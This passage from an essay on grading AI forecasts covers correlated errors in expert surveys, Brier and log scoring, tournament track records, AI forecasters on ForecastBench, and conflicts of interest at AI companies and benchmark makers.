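If the errors were independent, *m* people would give a variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective sample size, the number of independent opinions that would carry as much information as the group:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 2,778 people and *r* = 0.1, the effective sample size is 2,778 / 278.7, or about 10. With *r* = 0.01, it is about 97. As *n* grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it.

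| People who answered | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 20 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| 162 | 162 | 62 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| 300 | 300 | 75 | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| 2,778 | 2,778 | 97 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

At *r* = 0.1, 2,778 answers would have been worth only half an independent opinion more than 162, so the dispute over whether 162 were enough hardly matters. The 2023 average of 16.2% has a standard error of 0.6 points if errors are independent, but if *r* is 0.1, it would typically miss the well-informed answer by nearly 8 points.

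*r* measures how correlated people's errors are, which is different from how closely their answers agree. Two people who both know the right answer agree perfectly but have no error to correlate, while two people who give very different answers can still share a large error if both are too high or both are too low. Kauk's 241 language models agreed closely. That alone doesn't show that their errors are correlated, but they probably are, because the models are likely to have learned from much of the same text.

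*r* is probably fairly high among AI researchers. The people in Grace and colleagues' survey publish at the same six venues, read the same papers and watch the same product launches. Their forecast for when machines will beat people at every task moved one year between the 2016 and 2022 waves, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years, to 2047, between the 2022 and 2023 waves, and ChatGPT came out between those two waves. Much of that change may have been sensible learning. But if one event can move the whole field's forecast, a misleading event can too, and surveying more researchers won't reveal the mistake. The questionnaire also raises *r*, because respondents are likely to misread an awkward question in the same direction.

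There is also evidence against a very high *r*. Answers to the extinction questions vary enormously, and respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to beat people at every task 11 years earlier than the rest did. Such differences suggest that correlation is stronger within communities than between them, so it matters which communities respondents are recruited from. Suppose two equally large communities have errors with a correlation of 0.2 within each community and none between them. Each community alone is worth at most five independent opinions and the two together at most ten, while doubling the number of respondents from one community would add almost nothing.

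A researcher can estimate *r* from questions that have since been settled. The formula compares two averages over those questions, *V*, the variance of people's answers around the group's own average, and *M*, their squared error against what happened:

*r* = 1 − *V*/*M*

The spread of forecasts around their average reflects only the errors that individuals don't share, so the rest of the squared error must be common to everyone. For example, if forecasts of when AI will reach certain milestones are typically off by 10 years but spread around their average by only 8, then the shared fraction of the squared error, *r*, is 1 − 64/100, or 0.36. The survey would then be equivalent to fewer than three independent opinions, however many people answered.

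Grace and colleagues have published their anonymised answers, so anyone could estimate *r* from the narrower tasks that AI can now do. The estimate would be rough because few questions have been settled, and the sample would be biased because tasks that AI hasn't yet managed can't be scored. An *r* estimated from questions about computer games also may not apply to questions about extinction. A grader should therefore report the effective sample size as a range.

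### Small panels and repeated panels

If the ceiling is low, money may be better spent on a small group that thinks hard than on a large one that answers quickly. Grace and colleagues estimated that their survey took a median of 16 minutes. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

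Random error is large with only 25 people. Even if the interviewees had been drawn at random, 20 out of 25 would be compatible with about 61% to 91% of the wider group. Interviews are better for learning people's reasons and who disagrees with whom than for estimating proportions. Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, a split that a single pooled median would have hidden.

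The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also had a small sample of AI experts. Grace and colleagues cite a 95% interval of 0.49% to 10% around those experts' median of 3%, a twentyfold range from random error alone. With a panel that small, recruiting more experts would help narrow the range.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has a design between the large survey and the small panel. It began in summer 2025 as a three-year series of monthly surveys, with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. That mix should make their errors less correlated on average, because economists and machine learning researchers rely on different evidence.

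The institute also surveys the same panel repeatedly. When a survey's average moves between two waves with different respondents, part of the change may come from who replied. Grace and colleagues could only check this indirectly, by confirming that the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences answered much like everyone else. Asking one panel the same question again mostly avoids this problem, as long as the members don't drop out. In the eighth wave, in June 2026, panellists forecast AI's impact on society by 2040 for a second time, which was the first repeat of a question from the opening wave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Many LEAP questions also have near-term answers, so they can be used to estimate *r* and score the panel's members.

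Members of a repeated panel can read the published results of earlier waves, and if they move towards the group's median, their errors become more correlated while the results look more settled. LEAP's experts show little sign of converging so far. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them gave an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem (a famous mathematical problem such as the Riemann hypothesis) by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. About half the variation in the panel's forecasts lies between experts. This is evidence that individual errors are large, but not that shared errors are small.

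LEAP recruited its panel carefully, but it also asked a confusing question. *Introducing LEAP* stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. A reader pointed out that the institute had actually asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for events. An expert who is certain of moderate progress, but expects a quarter of colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 25% to that question and 0% to the one that the post described. The institute later corrected the description. Anyone who graded the 23% on the panel's size and expertise would have rated it highly and missed this error.

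### What to record

A grader should record whom the researchers invited, how many people responded, and how many answered the particular question, and why, if fewer did. The grader should also record the result under other wordings and a range for the effective sample size. The entries below cover Grace and colleagues' 10% median on losing control of AI. The values of *r* are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
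|---|---|
| Group invited | 18,459 people who published at six AI venues in 2022 |
| Replies | 2,778 (15%) |
| Answers to this question | 661, a random subset |
| Known gaps | Industry staff and highly cited researchers replied less often |
| Other wordings | Medians of 5% on three related questions |
| Effective sample size | About 87 if *r* is 0.01, about 10 if *r* is 0.1 |

This estimate deserves a high rating for recruitment, since few expert surveys invite a whole field or check who didn't take part. Its rating for independence should be much lower. The grader should report the two ratings separately, because averaging them would imply that a better invitation list can make up for shared errors.

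## Rating track record

Averaging many opinions helps only if the people giving them know something about the question. Researchers test this by checking old forecasts against what happened. They use scoring rules, which are formulas that turn a stated probability and an outcome into a number.

### How scoring works

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Zero is also perfect here, and worse forecasts get more negative scores.

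| Forecast | Brier, if it passes | Brier, if it fails | Log, if it passes | Log, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe. Under the Brier score, someone who believes *p* but states *q* expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term doesn't depend on the stated forecast, and the second is zero only when *q* = *p*. A person who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.22 for saying 60% and 0.25 for saying 90%.

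A forecasting score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. As Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, anyone can get a perfect record by forecasting sunrises. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Few commentators publish their misses. But the report's predictions don't include probabilities, so its 48% hit rate could reflect good forecasting on hard questions or poor forecasting on easy ones.

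### The 2022 tournament, three years on

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best test so far of whether forecasting skill carries over to questions about human survival. Its superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them. Four of those were about AI benchmarks on which progress was faster than either group expected. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

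| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Under the log score, the experts did better by about 1.04 per question, which means they typically gave the actual result 2.8 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But the rapid improvement of language models lies behind all four, and if we count them as a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1. The results are also evidence about the speed of AI progress.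 The disagreement over whether the risk of extinction is 3% or 0.38% depends just as much on what people and AI systems would do once very capable AI existed.

Experts on climate technology instead overestimated progress. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate only where progress was fast.

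Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants, however, did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule but not that it beat the trend rule.

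The success of the no-change rule shows that ordinary accuracy can be a poor measure of how well a forecaster judges the risk of rare catastrophes. A forecaster using this rule would put the chance of human extinction at zero every year and get a perfect score every year that humanity survived.

The institute also sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the settled questions and compared the groups' views on risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the long-run risk estimates were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on individual scores, which would hide a modest relationship. Still, a grader can't use these scores to choose between the experts' and the superforecasters' extinction estimates.

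More of the tournament's questions settle in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he has, that single answer will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1.

### Scored predictions about AI

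A second test used only questions about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people's survey forecasts of where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, half expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome.

The forecasters did well at predicting AI test scores. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best AI score was 40.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, they predicted 88% and the result was about 81%. They were furthest off on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they predicted 62% and the result was 82%.

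They did worse on events outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own official rating of how dangerous its models were for cyber attacks, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Their average Brier score on these three questions was 0.26, slightly worse than if they had said 50% each time. Three questions prove little, but they are the closest thing in the survey to a forecast of risk.

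The respondents who expected machines that outperform humans by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. Epoch AI suggests this is because two forecasters can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree on how much evidence those scores give about replacing human workers. It gives Eli Lifland and the economist Ege Erdil as examples. A good record on benchmarks can't settle that disagreement, but it deserves weight when the estimate is about a benchmark.

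Scenarios are harder to score because they describe one future and attach no probabilities to it. Lifland and Kokotajlo therefore graded *AI 2027* by pace, where 1 means the world moved as fast as the scenario. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of that increase. OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion.

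The overall grade depends heavily on the averaging method. Averaging by category puts the pace at 58–66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 individual predictions are about computing power, which they consider a less central measure of progress. Their reason is sensible, but a forecaster who wanted a better grade could also have justified using the 84% median.

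Another difficulty is that the grade for METR's time horizons depends on which forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the group's model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group had published, which contained an error. An outside grader should use 0.66, since readers saw only the published curve.

The two forecasters also used the pace to correct the scenario's dates. At 65% of the original speed, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff shifted those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Ten months later, METR's new evidence from Anthropic had led their group to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so the year of scored predictions had been a poor guide to the next year.

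In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from the 1950s. The experts' dates were similar to the non-experts' dates and to those that had already proved wrong, and predictions commonly put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The study is a good reason not to trust a date an expert gives without support. It is less relevant to recent forecasts, which often come with probabilities, published inputs and questions that can be settled within a year.

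### A forecast of a Millennium Prize solution

One of the most quoted AI forecasts has settlement rules so strict that its score may mislead. In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median answers from 277 experts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

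On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, that he found with Anthropic's model Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is a library of roughly 17 million lines of code. On 21 November, two organisations behind the proof-checking software Lean endorsed the proof.

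Judged by the event, the panel's forecast was much too slow, but its question has not yet resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains the criteria. "Solved" means that the Clay institute accepts the solution, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. "Substantially assist" means that five specialists would agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without the AI.

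In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute acknowledged that the proof exists and has passed formal verification, but expected the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. The proof can therefore be accepted in late 2028 at the earliest. The 2027 question will settle as "no", and the 2030 question could too. The Poincaré conjecture is the only Millennium problem with a prize so far, and the award came more than seven years after publication.

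The superforecaster Dan Mayland read these rules and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. When 2027 ends, Mayland's Brier score for that year will be 0.0004, against 0.01 for the expert median. If a verified proof had been enough, Mayland would have scored 0.96 and the expert median 0.81, so the experts would have done better. But it would be unfair to rescore Mayland that way, because Mayland would have answered a looser question differently.

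The written reasons are more informative than the scores. Some panellists gave low numbers because of the two-year wait, and they were right. Others doubted that current AI could make such a discovery. One wrote that it did not seem able to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all", which was proved wrong within fifteen months. Two panellists who both answered 10% could have had different reasons, so a grader deciding whose views on AI to trust should read the reasons first.

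Other platforms asked narrower questions. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system "operating independently" and a peer-reviewed publication, so a proof that Alpöge guided wouldn't count. The median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

### Overestimated tail risks

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even very long track records would be no use for judging extinction estimates, because a forecaster could score well by being good at everyday questions while giving 1% to events whose real chance is one in a million. In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, both know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. They estimate that each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts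 with the log score, or a trillion with the Brier score, before there was a 95% chance that F had the better score. They call this kind of overestimation "simply empirically undetectable".

Anyone can check the arithmetic. Let *ε* be G's floor, 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability *p* below *ε*, which are a fraction *ε* of the questions. On each such event, F can expect to do better by this much:

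- log score: about *p* ln(*p*/*ε*) + *ε* − *p*
- Brier score: (*ε* − *p*)²

For *p* between 0 and *ε*, these average *ε*/4 and *ε*²/3. F's average advantage over all questions, *d*, is therefore *ε*²/4 = 0.000025 with the log score and *ε*³/3 ≈ 0.00000033 with the Brier score. On the log score, F averages −0.5 and G averages −0.500025.

Luck easily hides a gap that small. With probabilities spread evenly, the variance *V* of a single score is 0.25 for the log score and 0.039 for the Brier score. If F and G answer *N* questions each, and the questions are different, the gap between their averages has a standard error of √(2*V*/*N*). F comes out ahead 95% of the time when *d* is 1.645 standard errors, so

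*N* = 2 × 1.645² × *V* / *d*²

This gives about 2 billion questions for the log score and 2 trillion for the Brier score. The essay's footnote drops the constant factors and keeps only 1/*ε*⁴ and 1/*ε*⁶, so its log figure is about twenty times too low. The essay's argument is therefore stronger than stated, under its own assumptions.

The weak assumption is that F and G answer different questions. Most of the luck in that comparison comes from one of them getting harder questions. Tournament organisers can avoid this by giving everyone the same questions. F and G then have identical scores on 99% of them, and those scores cancel. The variance of the gap on a single question falls to about *ε*²/4 for the log score and *ε*⁴/3 for the Brier score. The required number of questions, 1.645² × variance / *d*², becomes roughly 11/*ε*² for the log score and 8/*ε*² for the Brier score. If the organisers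 ask only about events with a true probability below 1%, these numbers fall by another factor of a hundred.

| Questions put to F and G | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, all probabilities | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions, all probabilities | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same questions, all below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

These figures assume the total scores are normally distributed, but a few rare events decide most of the result. Allowing for that raises the figures in the bottom two rows by about a quarter.

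G's exaggeration is also mild, since the events G overestimates have an average true probability of 0.5%. Larger exaggeration can be detected with fewer forecasts. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 independent events expects three of them to happen. If the real chances are one in a million, almost certainly none will, and that outcome has only a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) under the 1% forecasts. The gap between the tournament's two groups would be easier still to test. If experts said 3% and superforecasters 0.38% on each of 100 independent questions, and none of the events happened, that result would have had a 5% chance under the experts' forecasts and a 68% chance under the superforecasters', so it would favour the superforecasters by about 14 to 1.

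Graders can therefore detect overestimated tail risks, at least for forecasters who answer many questions about rare events. Few forecasters do this now, and independent questions are hard to write because one financial crisis can cause a hundred unlikely bank failures at once. An overall score still reveals almost nothing about how someone handles small probabilities, as the gap of 0.000025 shows. Graders should ask for a separate score on questions with probabilities below, say, 5%.

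The essay also raises an objection that better statistics can't answer. Narayanan and Kapoor would not believe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year, because skill at one kind of question is no evidence of skill at a very different kind. Good scores on a thousand questions about dam failures and coups would show that a forecaster doesn't habitually exaggerate small risks, but not that the forecaster knows how a superintelligent system would behave. For extinction by 2100, the track record entry for both superforecasters and experts should be "no relevant record", which corresponds to F in the Admiralty Code, not E.

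### The penalty for saying "almost never"

The log score penalizes underestimating a small probability more than overestimating it. A forecaster who gives 1% to a one-in-a-million event loses about 0.01 each time. One who gives one in a million to an event with a 1% chance usually loses almost nothing, but loses 9.2 more than an accurate forecaster when the event happens, for an average loss of about 0.08. A forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the event occurs, which no later success can offset. The Brier score penalizes both mistakes equally, by an average of 0.0001 each.

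Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an unsure forecaster graded with the log score should state the higher end of their range. They state more accurately in a footnote that the best answer is the mean of the forecaster's distribution. If a forecaster thinks the true chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, the mean is about 3.4%, which is 34 times the middle value but well below the top one.

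That 3.4% is the right number for calculating expected losses, not an exaggeration, and a forecaster aiming for the best expected Brier score would report the same number. But readers may mistake it for the figure the forecaster thinks most likely. A grader can prevent this by recording the forecaster's range beside the number.

### Scoring forecasts that settle too late

Nobody can score an estimate for 2100 before people need to use it. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of useful estimates of existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good short-run proxies are hard to find.

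Reciprocal scoring partly avoids the wait for outcomes. The organisers reward forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say instead of what will happen. Forecasters who can't talk to the other group and know nothing about its habits can best predict its answer by thinking carefully about the question, so they have a reason to do that and report the result. The organisers can pay out as soon as everyone has answered. In trials on questions such as the effect of Covid-19 policies, the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. The 2022 tournament used it for its long-run questions.

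Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the method assumes more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that forecasters have no easier way to guess one another's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the first assumption holds for AI extinction, where forecasters have little evidence to find. The second may fail because the tournament's medians are now public. A participant in a repeat could take the old 3% or 0.38%, adjust it slightly and expect a good score. If everyone did so, the estimates would move closer together without anyone having learned anything.

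Reciprocal scores also can't reveal an error that both groups share. Two groups that read the same misleading papers will predict each other's forecasts very well. A grader should record a good reciprocal score as evidence that a forecaster took the task seriously, not as a track record.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems could supply some of the missing track records, because they can answer far more questions than people can. Alexander paid one system $8 for a forecast that took five minutes. At that price, a thousand questions about rare events would cost about $8,000, though someone would still have to write them and wait for the outcomes.

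AI systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters on questions that settle within months. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, also runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasts with superforecasters'. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that one from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on questions taken from prediction platforms. This happened sooner than forecasters had expected. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human score by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

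Critics had already objected to the comparison, and *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) collects their complaints. Its publisher, Good Judgment, sells superforecasters' work. The human score comes from a single round in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but comparing scores on different questions is a version of the problem with F and G. Many of the questions are about weather, sport or finance, where fast access to data helps more than judgement. Developers also enter many systems, so one may pass the superforecasters by chance.

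Good Judgment's strongest evidence was that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI on the platform questions, which require more judgement. Cassi's system has since overtaken them on those questions. The age of the human baseline is still a fair objection, and the institute concedes that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Superforecasters may also still have a small lead. A test of whether Google DeepMind's system matched them gave a p-value of 0.14, which means only that the data can't rule out equality.

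The Metaculus Cup avoids the baseline problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions, about fifty per season. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer season, the top ten included two AI systems and only two of the ten best humans from spring, and Preseen's system had fallen to fortieth. With so few questions, rankings depend heavily on luck, and Alexander's verdict of a "statistical dead heat" is reasonable.

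None of these contests includes long-range questions about unprecedented events. Alexander asked two of the systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. Alexander, who wants such a treaty, set the answers aside because the question was outside the range on which the systems had proved reliable, and admitted that this looked bad coming from someone urging others to trust the systems. Setting the answers aside was right by the standard for human forecasters, but only if Alexander would have done the same with an answer of 60%.

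## Rating incentives and conflicts of interest

Someone judging a question has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain from one of the possible answers, whether in money, attention, reputation or success for a cause. Most people who publish AI estimates have some reason to prefer one answer. Scott Alexander, for example, wanted the treaty that two AI systems rated very unlikely, so he had a reason to set their answers aside. A conflict doesn't make the judgement wrong, but it shows readers in which direction to look for an error.

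### Who gains from which estimate

| Group | An early date for human-level AI | A high P(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Attracts investors, customers and staff | May advertise the product's power, or bring regulation |
| Investors in AI | Supports share prices | Threatens them if governments step in |
| Safety organisations and their funders | Makes their work look urgent | Makes their work look important |
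| Sceptical academics and commentators | Weakens their published position | Weakens their published position |
| News outlets | Draws readers | Draws readers, as does an essay dismissing it |

Forecasts in which company leaders give dates have the clearest commercial value. Sarma and colleagues quote a March 2025 submission to the US government in which Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to perform like a Nobel laureate in several fields within one to two years. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei warned in September that AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November, such statements can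 also move their price. The company ended its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion, and the price has swung widely since (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). At that value, a 1% rise is worth $17.6 billion to shareholders.

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI has since said it met the first target on time (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). OpenAI made the forecast, directed its research towards it, defined the "intern" and judged the result. Forecasts like this can be accurate because people work to make them come true. Gordon Moore's observation about the steady improvement of computer chips became an industry plan, and he called it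 "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Hitting its own target is so weak evidence that OpenAI can forecast things it doesn't control.

People disagree about whether a high P(doom) helps an AI company. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings also advertise the technology's power. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that such warnings generate press and impress investors.

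Lawyers want a share prospectus to list every risk, because shareholders may sue over one that the company hid, while the people selling the shares want calm language. Anthropic's prospectus therefore doesn't settle how dangerous the company thinks its AI is. It warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). But the risk section from Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, runs to 50,400 words, so length is weak evidence of how dangerous a company thinks its product is. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for mentioning existential risk only briefly and "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to look like a normal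 company.

Safety organisations have interests too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, and demand for that work should grow as people worry more about AI. Ajeya Cotra built the biological anchors model for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of AI safety work. Early dates for transformative AI make such grants look urgent. But a foundation also wants accurate dates when deciding how to spend its money, and Cotra's median forecast in 2020 was 30 years away.

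Sceptics can have as much at stake. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence and promotes a different design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. Research on that design benefits if people expect today's leading systems to hit a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor have built a reputation on treating AI as a normal technology, and a sudden arrival of superintelligence would damage that reputation.

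Some outlets profit from publishing both sides of the debate. In September 2026 the newsletter Zeteo published an essay by Nate Soares, who thinks AI may kill everyone, and published Marx's reply a day later. Above the reply, the editor urged readers to buy a subscription.

Investors who own AI shares gain from forecasts of early AGI, and they can also trade on prediction markets. Sarma and colleagues warn that long-range questions on these markets attract so little money that a wealthy trader could move the price. Spending by large companies is also hard to interpret, since a firm may build data centres because it expects AGI soon or because it fears a rival will get there first.

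### How medicine measured the effect of sponsorship

Medical researchers can measure the effect of sponsorship because companies and independent funders both pay for trials of drugs and devices. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared the two kinds of trials. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The ratios below compare sponsored studies with the rest, and 1 means no difference.

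| How often studies had | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness that favoured the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 |
| Overall conclusions that favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Results on harms that favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 |
| Conclusions that agreed with their results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to support any conclusion.

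Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means hiding who received which treatment. They found no difference on the other standard checks, such as random assignment and follow-up. They concluded that sponsorship produces a bias that the standard checks miss. For example, a company could compare its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's. The trial would pass every check and still make the drug look better than it is.

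The choice of statistic can make the effect of funding on trial results look larger or smaller. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. The odds ratio is 2.9, but the ratio of the two percentages is only 1.15.

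Sponsored researchers may also slant their conclusions without inflating their numbers. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pools 49 animal experiments on statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. The independent studies found larger benefits. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies reached conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones, a gap that could just about be due to chance. Perhaps companies want accurate numbers at this stage because a mistake could lead them to run an expensive trial on people. If so, an AI company's private forecasts, which it uses to plan spending, may be more accurate than its public ones.

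GRADE has no separate criterion for sponsorship. Raters consider it mainly under publication bias, where the GRADE group advises them to be especially suspicious of small, company-funded trials. If a sponsor causes a visible flaw in a trial, raters can also lower the trial's rating for risk of bias. A large company-funded trial with no visible flaws can therefore keep its high rating. A scheme for AI estimates should record incentives separately, or raters will miss conflicts that leave no visible flaw.

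AI research has no evidence on conflicts of interest as good as medicine's. The closest is Field and colleagues' finding that researchers at leading AI companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. Company staff have a stake in that belief, but they also see unreleased systems, so better information could explain the gap.

### The FrontierMath case

A forecast can be affected by a conflict of interest even when the forecaster has none, because the data may come from someone who does. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark in its 2025 forecasting survey. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know this. The arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance.

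Because OpenAI had access to the problems, outsiders couldn't tell how much of a high score came from mathematical ability, though access doesn't show that OpenAI trained its models on them. Before the disclosure, outsiders didn't know they had a reason to ask. A benchmark's makers can reduce doubt about scores by keeping some problems from the sponsor and publishing the scores on those separately.

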